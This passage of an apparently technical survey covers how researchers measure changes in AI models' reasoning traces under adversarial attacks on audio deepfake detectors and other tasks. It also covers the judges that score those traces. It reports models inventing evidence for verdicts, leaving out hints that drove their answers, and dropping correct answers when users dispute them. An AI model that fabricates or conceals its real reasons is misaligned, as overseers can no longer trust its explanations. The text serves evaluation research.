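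Even a spoken correct answer changed the reasoning on some topics. On the emotion questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's rating was 2.88 when the voice gave the correct answer, slightly above its 2.64 for silence. This may be partly because the added voice has its own emotion, which an accurate trace might well mention. Ratings stayed above 4.2 for animal sounds, where a human voice is harder to confuse with the evidence.

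The scale also has no clear place for traces that have nothing in common but do not contradict each other. A rating of 1 is reserved for contradiction, so the judge has to decide what rating to give when the model describes a barking dog in one trace and reports hearing nothing in the other. Rating shared content and contradiction separately would avoid this problem.

### Why high similarity on silence is a failure

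With the clip fully silenced, Audio Flamingo 3 still received an average rating of 3.65 on MMAU. A high rating is a bad sign here, although in most attack experiments it would mean that the attack had barely affected the reasoning. The only accurate trace for a silent clip is one that reports silence, so a trace that still resembles the clean one must be describing sounds that are not in the clip or repeating the question in general terms. Qwen2.5-Omni frequently reported no audible signal, which is the better response but lowered its rating to 2.35 on animal sounds.

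The result also casts doubt on the clean traces. If a model gives much the same reasons with and without the recording, it may not have drawn them from the recording. The question and its answer options are text, so a model can build a plausible trace from them alone. A researcher could check this by comparing each silent trace with clean traces for other clips with similar questions. If these pairs are rated as similar as pairs from the same clip, the resemblance comes from the question.

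An average of 3.65 could also come from different sets of traces. The judge might have given nearly every pair a 3 or a 4, or it might have given 66% of pairs a 5 and the rest a 1. The second pattern would mean the model invented a full account for about two-thirds of the clips and noticed the silence in the others. Counting the traces that mention silence would be a more direct test than any similarity score.

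Partial silence is harder to interpret. If a dog barks throughout a clip, a model can still identify it after 60% of the clip is silenced, and the model's trace ought to stay the same. But the same amount of silence may remove all the evidence for a question that depends on one spoken word.

### Comparing stance aspect by aspect

In deepfake detection, it often matters most whether the reasons still point to "fake". Nguyen and colleagues studied six-part traces, which let us check this one aspect at a time. The aspects come from earlier research that sorted 24,240 written answers from 1,212 people who had tried to spot fake voices, so they reflect what human listeners pay attention to.

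Nguyen and colleagues tested coherence by using a classifier to decide whether the text on each aspect supports the model's own verdict. Measuring an attack's effect on stance instead requires comparing the clean and attacked text on the same aspect. The same kind of classifier can do this if it checks each text separately against "fake" and "real". The text's stance is the only verdict it supports, or "neither" if it supports neither. The score is the share of aspects whose stance is the same in both runs.

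In this invented example, the attack adds street noise to a synthetic clip.

| Aspect | Clean trace | Attacked trace | Same stance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and pitch | Flat pitch (fake) | Flat pitch (fake) | Yes |
| Hesitations | No hesitations (fake) | Never says "um" (fake) | Yes |
| Speed | Mechanically even (fake) | Mechanically even (fake) | Yes |
| Speaking style | Sounds scripted (fake) | Accent drifts between words (fake) | Yes |
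| Signs of life | No breaths (fake) | Noise would hide any breaths (neither) | No |
| Recording quality | Unnaturally clean silence (fake) | Traffic, as in a real street (real) | No |

The agreement is 4 out of 6, and the table also shows where the attack had an effect. Word overlap would have penalised the new wording about hesitations, although that change doesn't matter here. But stance agreement also ignores the change in speaking style, where the model replaced one reason with an unrelated one for the same conclusion. If the accent doesn't really drift, the attack has made the model give false evidence without lowering the score. A model that describes every clip as suspicious would also get perfect agreement, because its stance never changes. Stance agreement therefore works best alongside a measure of content and on a test set that includes genuine recordings.

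### Matching the traces step by step

A single score for a whole trace can hide one bad step among many good ones. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, developed a set of scores that work on individual steps, and later research on reasoning traces has built on it. The central calculation takes each step *hᵢ* of a trace and finds the most similar sentence *sⱼ* in another text:

alignment of *hᵢ* = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*hᵢ*, *sⱼ*)] ÷ 2

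The other text is usually the question, but it can be a reference solution, and in an attack experiment the clean trace can serve as the reference. The average alignment measures how much of the attacked trace has a counterpart in the clean one. Matching each clean step against the attacked trace instead, and taking the lowest alignment, shows whether the attacked trace has lost a step. Suppose that three of four clean steps have close matches, with alignments of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and the fourth has a best match of only 0.70. The average is still 0.90, which would hide the missing step, so the minimum is needed to find it.

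(One of the scores in ROSCOE has the name "faithfulness", but it measures how closely the steps match the question. It doesn't test whether they produced the answer.)

Alignment relies on embeddings, so it also handles negation poorly. ROSCOE also includes scores based on a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. Golovneva and colleagues apply the classifier to pairs of steps within a trace, and to pairs of a step and a sentence from the question. Applying it to pairs of clean and attacked steps could catch the negated trace in the first example.

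ROSCOE takes the highest contradiction probability over all pairs of steps, so one misjudged pair is enough to signal a contradiction. Two ten-step traces have 100 pairs. If the classifier wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of pairs, independently of each other, 63% of harmless comparisons would contain a false alarm. Clean reruns would show how often this happens in practice.

To test their scores, Golovneva and colleagues inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning, such as missing steps and wrong arithmetic, and checked whether each score separated damaged chains from intact ones. They measured this with *Somers' D*, which takes every pair of one damaged and one intact chain and subtracts the share that the score ranks incorrectly from the share it ranks correctly. A value of 1 means the score ranks every pair correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

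Across six datasets, ROUGE-L reached 0.11 to 0.37, and ROSCOE's alignment scores reached 0.76 to 1.00. The contradiction scores reached 0.92 on one set of logical deductions but only 0.33 on a set of mathematics problems. Each figure is the best result over several types of error, so the figures overstate how well the scores perform. They also come from comparing a trace with its question, so they are only indirect evidence about comparing two traces.

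Golovneva and colleagues also found that no single threshold works for every dataset. A threshold that separated damaged from intact chains in one dataset would have marked almost every chain in another as damaged, including the intact ones.

### Following the answer through the trace

Similarity scores measure how much the text has changed but not when the attack took hold. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, describe a measure that can help with this. They cut a trace off at some point *t*, have the model complete it *N* times, and count how many completions end in the same answer *y* as the original trace:

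stability at *t* = (completions that end in *y*) ÷ *N*

Replacing *y* with the correct answer gives what they call the *potential* of the partial trace. They used it to find which steps help a model solve competition mathematics and did not study attacks, but the calculation works equally well on clean and attacked traces.

Suppose a synthetic clip gets the verdict "fake" in the clean run and "real" in the attacked run. A researcher can cut both traces off after each aspect, have the model complete them, and count the completions that end in "fake". If that share starts at 65% for the attacked trace and drops to 20% after the comment on breathing, the attack took effect at that comment. If it starts at 5%, the attack had nearly settled the verdict before the model wrote any reasons, and the reasons may have had little influence on it. Checking whether they did requires tests of faithfulness.

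Producing a curve with this method takes many tokens. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 completions per point, which would take about 640,000 tokens for ten points along a 1,000-token trace. The curves are also erratic even without an attack. On one set of competition problems, the potential, or chance of success, rose steadily in between 15% and 45% of successful traces, depending on the model. In the others, it fell at some point before recovering. A dip in one attacked trace is therefore weak evidence that the attack had an effect, unless clean reruns show no similar dip.

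Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, use a test that needs less compute and challenges the model's reasoning. They create two branches at a chosen point in the trace. In the neutral branch, they ask the model to summarise and give its answer. In the adversarial branch, they add "Wait, I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and ask for a corrected answer. The model makes four attempts in each branch, writing at most ten tokens per attempt.

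The first part of the score is the overlap between the two sets of answers. Each distinct answer is counted in both sets, and the overlap is the sum of the lower counts divided by the sum of the higher counts. Suppose the neutral branch gives 12, 12, 12 and 15, and the adversarial branch gives 12, 12, 15 and 15. The lower counts are 2 for the answer 12 and 1 for the answer 15, the higher counts are 3 and 2, and the overlap is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

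The second part compares the model's average confidence in each branch, calculated from the probabilities of the words it writes:

confidence stability = *e*^(−3 × |difference in confidence|)

If confidence is 0.9 in the neutral branch and 0.8 in the adversarial one, this gives 0.74. The total is a weighted average of the two parts. With a weight of 0.7 on the answers, one of the settings Cheng and colleagues used, the total is 0.64.

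They aimed to save computation by stopping a model once its answer had settled, which they took to be when the total reached 0.90 or 0.95. This cut reasoning text by 30% to 40% with little or no loss of overall accuracy. In an attack experiment, the total could show that a model has become less settled on an answer it still gives. If the clean trace scores 0.95 halfway through and the attacked one scores 0.64, the attack has had an effect that may not be visible in the verdict or the wording. The test has so far covered only text models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

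Stable reasoning can still be wrong. On Olympiad-level problems, Cheng and colleagues found that traces leading to a correct answer became steadily more stable, while those leading to a wrong answer remained volatile. But Bachmann and colleagues found that correct answers were not always more stable, and that a model can commit to a wrong one very early. The two tests differ, since one challenges the reasoning and the other lets it continue undisturbed. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that, on difficult problems, the branches can stably agree on a wrong answer. A successful attack may likewise produce a wrong answer that is stable from the first line.

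### Calibrating a score with known damage

A drop of 0.08 or half a point has no obvious meaning on any score. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) offers a way to interpret such a drop. Earlier tests, including those for ROSCOE, mostly used two labels for a trace, damaged or intact. Nandi and colleagues made between zero and six edits to each trace, drawn at random from 14 types, and lowered its quality label by 0.1 for each edit. A good score should fall as the number of edits rises.

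The traces came from five language models that had assessed 8,600 political claims. ROSCOE's average Somers' D on them was only 0.06 to 0.10, far below the results in its original tests. A language model that rated the quality of each trace did no better, at 0.01 to 0.05. Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE's scores depend on the kinds of error used to develop them. That is plausible, but the task was also new, the damage was graded, and they replaced ROSCOE's specially trained embedding model with a general one.

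Their own metric, MarODE, reached a Somers' D of 0.24 to 0.29. It averages three parts: whether each step is most closely related to its neighbours, whether the steps support one another without repetition, and whether they agree with the available evidence. Even this result is modest, because a Somers' D of 0.27, ignoring ties, means ranking about 64 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by guessing.

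MarODE also scores the quality of a single trace, so it doesn't measure how far an attacked trace has moved from the clean one. A smooth argument that a synthetic voice is real could score as well as the clean trace it replaced, unless the evidence exposes the error.

The graded edits may be more useful for attack experiments than the metric. A researcher can apply one, two or more edits to clean traces, calculate the similarity to the originals each time, and report that an attack moved the traces about as far as three edits did. The edits would need more care than in the original design, where surface noise lowers the label as much as a disrupted argument does. For a deepfake detector, one edit should be a single "not" added to the conclusion, tested on its own. If that edit barely changes the similarity score, the score will also miss an attack that reverses the model's reasoning in the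 same way.

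## Measuring whether the reasoning supports the verdict

A single "not" can reverse a conclusion while barely changing a similarity score, so some measures consider only which verdict the reasons favour. *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen and Le, 2026), an earlier version of *SARA*, defines coherence and dissonance this way.

Their classifier, a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained for the task, gives each of the six aspects in a trace a stance, either "fake" or "real". (It matched human labels closely in a small check.) An aspect counts as agreement if its stance equals the verdict:

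*E*(*rᵢ*, *c*) = 1 if the stance of *rᵢ* is *c*, and 0 otherwise

Here *rᵢ* is the text on aspect *i* and *c* is the model's own verdict. Coherence averages this over all *N* clips, and dissonance averages the opposite over the *W* clips with wrong verdicts:

coherence of aspect *i* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *E*(*rᵢ*, *c*), over all clips

dissonance of aspect *i* = (1 ÷ *W*) × Σ [1 − *E*(*rᵢ*, *c*)], over wrongly labelled clips

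The *shift* in either score is its value under attack minus its value in the clean run.

Stance depends on how the text interprets an observation, so the same observation can support either verdict. In one of the traces Nguyen and Le used for training, perfectly fluent speech is "a significant red flag" and supports "fake". In another, fluent speech without hesitations is typical of a real person and supports "real". Both passages agree with their verdicts, so both are coherent. A model that can interpret the same feature either way can get a high score whatever it answers.

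The classifier also has no "neither" option, so it must label a comment that street noise would hide any breathing as "fake" or "real", although the comment supports neither. A coherence score below 100% doesn't always indicate a fault. If four aspects point to "fake" and two to "real", "fake" is a sensible verdict, but the trace's coherence is only 67%.

### Reading a rise or fall in coherence

Nguyen and Le call a rise in coherence under attack "coherence resistance" and a sharp fall "coherence erosion". They add that if coherence rises and the verdict is wrong, the model is fabricating explanations. These interpretations can be wrong, because coherence compares the reasons with a verdict that the attack may also have changed. The invented cases below all start with a synthetic clip that the model correctly labels "fake".

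| Attacked verdict | Aspects that support "fake", clean → attacked | Coherence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 4 → 6 of 6 | Rises, 67% → 100% | The reasons moved towards the right answer |
| "Fake" | 5 → 2 of 6 | Falls, 83% → 33% | The reasons moved towards the wrong answer, but the verdict held |
| "Real" | 4 → 1 of 6 | Rises, 67% → 83% | The reasons moved with the verdict |
| "Real" | 5 → 5 of 6 | Falls, 83% → 17% | The verdict changed and the reasons didn't |

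The second case resembles an example from Nguyen and Le in which a model still labels a noisy deepfake "fake" but explains that the voice is clear and sounds like a normal person.

Once the verdict has changed, coherence is a poor measure of how much the reasoning changed. In the last case, coherence drops sharply even though the reasoning did not change. For coherence to stay at 83%, four of the six aspects would have had to switch from supporting the old verdict to supporting the new one.

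A rise is ambiguous too. Suppose only two aspects supported "fake" in the clean run, and the same two do so under attack. Coherence doubles from 33% to 67% although no aspect changed its stance. More generally, let *s* be the share of aspects that support "fake" in the clean run and *s′* the share under attack:

verdict stays "fake": coherence shift = *s′* − *s*

verdict changes to "real": coherence shift = 1 − *s* − *s′*

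In the second formula, coherence rises whenever *s* and *s′* add up to less than 1. A wrong verdict with higher coherence therefore doesn't prove that the attack made the model invent new reasons, because the reasons may have been present before the attack.

### How the two scores fit together

With only two labels, a wrong verdict on a synthetic clip has to be "real", and reasons that contradict it have to support "fake". Dissonance is therefore the share of reasoning on misclassified clips that points to the true label. The rest of the reasoning on those clips agrees with the wrong verdict, so overall coherence is a weighted average:

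coherence = (share right × coherence when right) + (share wrong × (1 − dissonance))

Replacing (1 − dissonance) with dissonance gives the share of all reasoning that supports the true label. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a formula that uses only published scores:

share supporting the true label = coherence − share wrong × (1 − 2 × dissonance)

The first equation also weakens Nguyen and Le's interpretation that a trade-off between coherence and dissonance constrains these models. They base it on a correlation of −0.79 between the two scores, but some negative correlation follows from the definitions alone. If an attack makes half the verdicts wrong, for example, half of the coherence score is 1 − dissonance. A better test would correlate dissonance with coherence on the correctly labelled clips, since those two scores share no data.

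### A 45-point rise with almost no change in the reasoning

The paper's most striking case is gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, on clips in which a synthetic American female voice reads a script. With the original scripts, the model's accuracy was 54.4%, its coherence 50.0% and its dissonance 4.3%. Rewording the scripts made every correct verdict wrong, while coherence rose to 95.3% and dissonance was 4.7%. The last two figures add up to 100%, as the equation implies when no verdict is right.

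Nguyen and Le conclude that the reworded scripts separated the reasoning from the sound and made the model produce a consistent but false justification. The clean scores point to another explanation. Take 1,000 pieces of clean reasoning, each covering one aspect of one clip:

1. Wrong verdicts account for 456 pieces. Of these, 4.3%, or 20, support "fake", and the other 436 support "real".
2. Coherence of 50.0% means that 500 pieces agree with their verdict. The 436 are among them, so the other 64 must accompany right verdicts.
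3. Right verdicts account for 544 pieces. Only 64 of these support "fake", so 480 support "real" even though the model answered "fake".

| | Clean, supports "fake" | Clean, supports "real" | Attacked, supports "fake" | Attacked, supports "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "fake" (right) | 64 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict "real" (wrong) | 20 | 436 | 47 | 953 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 47 | 953 |

About 92% of the reasoning in the clean run supported "real", compared with 95% under attack. That share rose by less than 4 points, while coherence rose by 45. The model wrote much the same kind of reasons in both runs, but it answered "fake" slightly more than half the time in the clean run and always answered "real" under attack.

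The 95.3% coherence also doesn't show that the verdicts followed from the reasons. If a model always answers "real", its coherence equals the share of its reasoning that supports "real", even if the reasons have no influence on the answer. In the clean run, the reasons and verdicts agreed 50% of the time, only slightly more than the 46% or so expected if they had been unrelated (0.916 × 0.456 + 0.084 × 0.544).

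The calculation rests on some assumptions:

- **All the clips are synthetic.** This is very likely, since speech software reads every script. If some clips were genuine, 92% would still be the share of reasoning that supports the wrong label.
- **The three clean scores cover the same clips.** The definitions imply this. If the clean coherence score covered only correctly labelled clips, the share supporting "real" would be 71%, and the attack would have moved the reasoning much further.
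- **The attacked scores also cover those clips.** They might instead cover only the clips that the model first labelled correctly, as the attack success rate does. The fair comparison would then be with the 544 pieces in the top row, of which 88% supported "real". The reasoning would have moved by 7 points, while coherence on those clips went from 12% to 95%.

The result also depends on the classifier. If it tends to label vague or neutral text "real", both the 92% and the 95% are too high.

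The American male voice shows the opposite pattern. Coherence rose by only 10.6 points, from 71.5% to 82.1%. But the same formula, assuming that verdicts wrong from the start stayed wrong, puts the share of reasoning that supports "real" at 38% before the attack and 74% after it. Someone comparing coherence shifts would conclude that the attack affected the model's reasoning much more with the female voice, when the reverse is true. (The formula works for individual voices but not for averages across voices, because an average of products is not the product of the averages.)

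### What to publish together

Readers can calculate every score discussed so far from a table of counts like the one for Gemma, with clean and attacked runs side by side. The table shows the stance of the reasoning, coherence for right and wrong verdicts separately, and how much data each percentage is based on.

The split matters because contradictions also occur alongside right answers. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied models that reason about images after training that rewards correct answers. They sorted one model's responses to visual puzzles into four groups:

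| | Reasoning consistent with answer | Reasoning inconsistent with answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 62.6% | 12.9% |
| Wrong answer | 21.0% | 3.6% |

About 15% of the wrong answers clashed with their reasoning, which is roughly what dissonance measures, but so did 17% of the right answers. For this model, a clash was therefore almost no help in judging whether an answer was wrong. These responses were produced without an attack, but an attack experiment needs the same comparison between right and wrong answers before anyone treats dissonance as a sign of error.

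Counts matter most when wrong verdicts are rare. With the American male voice, Qwen2-Audio's dissonance was 0.0% in the clean run and 9.3% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 98.9%, so if the test had 1,000 clips, the 0.0% would be based on only 11 wrong verdicts. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), which tests how models respond when users dispute correct answers, reports Wilson intervals for small groups like this. These confidence intervals have a nonzero width even when the observed share is 0%. For 0 out of 11, the interval runs up to 26%, so the apparent rise to 9.3% could easily be chance.

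Researchers should also report the responses they couldn't score. On a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Cao and colleagues give the same model an inconsistency rate of 15.8% in one table, while the groups in another table add up to a rate of 60.7%. The most likely explanation is that the first figure excludes responses with no readable reasoning or answer, while the second counts them as inconsistent. If an attack makes a model ramble until it hits its length limit, this choice could determine whether the attack appears to reduce coherence.

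Sometimes a model gives hardly any reasoning to score. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the model LLaVA to label images as persuasive or unpersuasive, using only the labels. When they asked it to give reasons before its label, it failed in 86.4% of cases. A coherence score for that model would cover only the other 13.6%.

Their own consistency test is also stricter than matching stances, because their judge, GPT-5, decides whether the reasons are sufficient to derive the decision. A trace that leans slightly towards "persuasive" might pass a stance test and fail this one, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

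### When there are more than two possible answers

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the model answers D, and its reasoning concludes B. The reasoning contradicts the wrong verdict but doesn't point to the truth, so dissonance no longer has the meaning it has with two labels. It splits into two parts:

| Reasoning concludes | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
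| The right answer | Agreement | Contradiction that points to the truth |
| The same wrong answer as the verdict | Impossible | Agreement |
| Another wrong answer | Contradiction | Contradiction that points elsewhere |
| Nothing definite | No stance | No stance |

A contradiction between the reasoning and the verdict could help a reviewer recover the right answer only if the reasoning supports that answer. Other contradictions might still signal that something went wrong.

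Li and colleagues used questions with up to ten options. Their judge reads the trace and a list of the valid letters, then gives the letter that the trace concludes, or "N" if the conclusion is unclear. It isn't given the question or the correct answer, which makes it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself and mistake its own answer for the model's. They then sort the responses by whether the trace was right and whether the answer was right. This works well for finding correct reasoning with a wrong answer. But with ten options, the group in which both are wrong includes traces that agree with the answer and traces that reach a different wrong answer. To calculate coherence, a researcher has to record the letters as well as whether they were right.

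Another way to find the stance is to hide the answer and have a model continue the reasoning. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, and told the models to follow the student's logic without correcting it. They sorted the continuations by whether they reached the student's wrong answer, the correct answer or neither.

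| Model | Student's answer | Correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |

The strongest model in the table performed worst because it usually corrected the mistake in the student's reasoning. In an attack experiment, a judge that does this would report that faulty reasoning pointed to the right answer, making dissonance look higher than it is. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Opus's match with the student's answer to only 25.7%. Some mismatches may not be the judge's fault, since some of the flawed solutions may not lead to the answer given.

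Cao and colleagues use a judge that extracts the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer and compares them, instead of continuing the text. The label is "Yes" if they mean the same, "No" if they differ, and "None" if one of them is missing. This suits free-form answers, where "half" and "0.5" should match. But they count both "No" and "None" as inconsistent. An attack experiment should count them separately, because reasoning that has become too vague to support any answer is different damage from reasoning that supports the opposite answer.

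*Consistency rate* is a simpler score. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) defines it as the share of responses whose answer a judge calls consistent with the reasoning. It is the counterpart of overall coherence, but the judge gives only a yes or no, so the judgments don't record which answer the inconsistent reasoning supported. The calculation for Gemma would therefore be impossible with more than two possible answers.

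A judge can still extract the wrong conclusion when a trace contains two. In one problem used by Ikram and colleagues, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for reasoning that would lead to a student's wrong answer of 4. The model correctly worked out that the package held 10 spoons, then added an unjustified step, 10 − 6 = 4. A judge that takes the last conclusion would find the trace coherent, while one that follows the main argument would find that it supports 10. The judge's instructions need to specify which conclusion counts as the stance, and the same rule has to apply to clean and attacked runs.

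The number of options also affects the score a model can reach by chance. If stances and verdicts were random, they would agree half the time with two labels and a tenth of the time with ten. A coherence of 60% is therefore close to chance in a two-label deepfake test but far above it in a ten-option quiz.

### Open-ended answers

Some questions have no list of options and no single right answer, such as how to handle a moral dilemma. Dissonance is then undefined, because no verdict is wrong. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, instead asks whether the answer follows from the reasoning and sorts failures into six types:

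| Type | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Absent | The text restates the question or offers a general preamble |
| Contradictory | The reasoning supports incompatible conclusions |
| Confused | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion |
| Reversal | The reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another |
| Abandonment | The reasoning raises specific concerns that the answer ignores |
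| Perfunctory | The reasoning is too thin to have produced so specific an answer |

The judge checks for the types in this order and stops at the first match. Considering several possibilities before settling on one doesn't count as a failure. Only reversal resembles the contradictions measured by coherence in deepfake detection. A single inconsistency rate would not distinguish an attack that causes reversals, which give a reviewer a clear conflict to investigate, from one that makes the reasoning perfunctory and leaves the reviewer little to examine.

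Santano applied the method to AI safety evaluations and found rates from 0% to 26%. The highest was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training. However, the provider returned only a summary of that model's reasoning, often a few short sentences. The summary may have left out the step connecting the reasons to the answer, so the inconsistency may have been in the summary rather than the reasoning. In an attack experiment, summaries would affect the clean and attacked runs alike, so the difference between their rates would be more trustworthy than either rate alone, provided the attack didn't change how much the summaries left out.

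## Checking the judge that reads the traces

A script can compare two verdicts by matching the words "fake" and "real", but stance, coherence and dissonance need a judge to interpret the text. The judge's mistakes can look like changes in the model's reasoning, especially if an attack makes traces vaguer or stranger and the judge misreads them more often than clean ones.

Five precautions reduce this risk:

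1. Show the judge only the trace and the possible answers. Hide the question, the right answer and any sign of whether the run was clean or attacked.
2. Have at least two people label a sample of traces without seeing the judge's labels.
3. Run a second judge from a different model family on the same traces, since related models may make the same mistakes.
4. Let the judge answer "unclear", and report how often it does.
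5. Calculate error rates separately for clean and attacked traces.

Hiding too much from the judge can prevent it from classifying a trace correctly. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. One model reasoned that a room had a single curtain, then answered "C", which stood for two. A judge needs the list of options to detect that contradiction. Li and colleagues give their judge only the valid letters, so it may have to label a trace unclear if the trace ends with an option's wording and never gives its letter. Showing the judge the options but not the question avoids both problems.

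The judge's instructions for incomplete responses also affect the results. Zhao and colleagues tell their judge to answer "yes, consistent" when a response contains no reasoning and "no" when the final answer is missing. An attack that made a model skip its reasoning would therefore raise the model's measured consistency.

### Comparing judges with people and with each other

The table shows how four research teams checked their judges. The rows cover Nguyen and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, in that order.

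| Task | Main judge | What it decides | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio deepfakes | Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | Whether each aspect supports "fake" or "real" | Human labels on 100 traces | 95.19% micro-F1 |
| Arithmetic and commonsense | GPT-3.5-turbo | Whether the reasoning is correct | Human labels on 50 examples from each of three datasets | Around 80% agreement |
| Users disputing answers | Qwen3-32B | Which option the trace concludes, if any | GPT-4o on 260 traces | 86% agreement on the key group |
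| Questions about pictures | Qwen3-32B | Whether the reasoning matches the answer | GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B | Fleiss' kappa of 0.850 on 3DSRBench and 0.884 on CVBench |

These results use different scales, so they don't rank the judges. None of them gives separate error rates for clean and attacked traces.

*F1* combines how often a label is right when the judge gives it with how often the judge gives it when it should. "Micro" means the calculation pools all six aspects. With a score of 95.19%, the deepfake judge probably mislabels roughly one aspect in twenty. The 100 traces contain 600 aspects, but aspects from the same trace are related, so the sample is less informative than 600 separate texts would be.

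An agreement of 80% between the judge and people is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier research found similar agreement for language-model judges, but they use their judge to count a fairly rare event, a right answer with reasoning that the attack has made wrong. Their average success rates for five models were between about 4% and 15%, less than the judge's 20% disagreement with people. The true rates are lower than reported if the judge mostly rejected sound reasoning and higher if it mostly missed errors, and the agreement figure alone can't show which.

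Their procedure can also select traces that the judge wrongly rejected. When the attack inserts stray text, the judge checks the reasoning up to six times per question, and the attack counts as a success at the first rejection. If the judge wrongly rejected sound reasoning 5% of the time, independently at each check, six checks would produce at least one false rejection for 26% of questions. The real rate must be lower for at least one model, Qwen2.5-7B, since this attack succeeded on only 3.7% of its questions on average. Rescoring the final traces with a second judge not used in the search could remove most of this bias.

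(A second human check in the same paper found that 88% to 98% of altered questions kept their meaning. That supports the fairness of the attack, but it says nothing about how well GPT-3.5-turbo judges reasoning.)

### What a second judge can and can't confirm

Li and colleagues had a particular reason to use a second judge, because Qwen3-32B was both their main judge and the main model they tested. They gave GPT-4o, from OpenAI, the same instructions and the same traces. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

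| Label from the main judge | Traces | Same letter | Unclear | Different letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right answer | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer | 100 | 86 | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | 60 | 56 | 1 | 3 |

The judges agreed on 93% of all 260 traces, but on only 86% of those in the middle row, the ones the experiment is about. Li and colleagues reasonably infer that these traces are more ambiguous as a group. Counting only the cases that GPT-4o confirmed would reduce a measured rate of 50% to 43%.

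This check can expose false positives, but it is much weaker at finding cases that the main judge missed. The researchers chose the traces using the main judge's labels, so the 86% applies only to cases that judge had already put in the middle row. Both judges read the same text, cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed a conclusion from a long trace, both judges labeled the trace without it.

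Zhao and colleagues had three judges label all the traces. *Kappa* measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. On the five main test sets it ranged from 0.809 to 0.884, and all three judges gave the same label to between 89% and 94% of responses. This strong agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of Qwen3-32B. This was worth checking because the five open reasoning models in the main tests were all fine-tuned versions of an earlier model from Qwen3-32B's developer. A small comparison with human labels also showed high agreement.

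However, all three judges followed the same instructions, so a flaw in those instructions would affect all of them. Their agreement shows only that different models apply the instructions in the same way. The figures also average over clean and altered inputs, so they could hide a drop in agreement under one kind of attack.

### Three classifiers and three different rates

Agreement can be far lower when the instructions differ. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The traces came from 12 openly available models answering 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The classifiers had to decide whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

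- A pattern matcher searched for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
- A two-stage pipeline used the same patterns, then sent the remaining traces to three language models for a majority vote. It found an acknowledgement in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, was meant to assess whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It said yes for 69.7%.

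The pipeline could not score lower than the pattern matcher, because its second stage only added acknowledgements. Comparing the pipeline with Sonnet is more informative, and the result varies greatly with the type of hint.

| Source of the hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Traces labelled differently | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 44% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49% | 0.11 |
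| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29% | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 18% | 0.35 |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19% | 0.42 |

(The pattern matcher's published rates by type of hint average about 82%, which doesn't fit its overall 74.4%, so the table omits them.)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters in the first row. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of those traces, but the pipeline accepted so many that chance alone would produce 53.7% agreement, so kappa is only 0.06. Of the 885 traces they disagreed on, 883 were accepted only by the pipeline and 2 only by Sonnet.

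In a typical dispute that Young describes, a model writes that a professor suggested B, then says that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pipeline counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Data attached to the question caused the opposite disagreement, because Sonnet accepted vague phrases such as "expected format" as acknowledgements even though they matched none of the pipeline's patterns.

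The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The gap between the two classifiers ranged from 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points across models.

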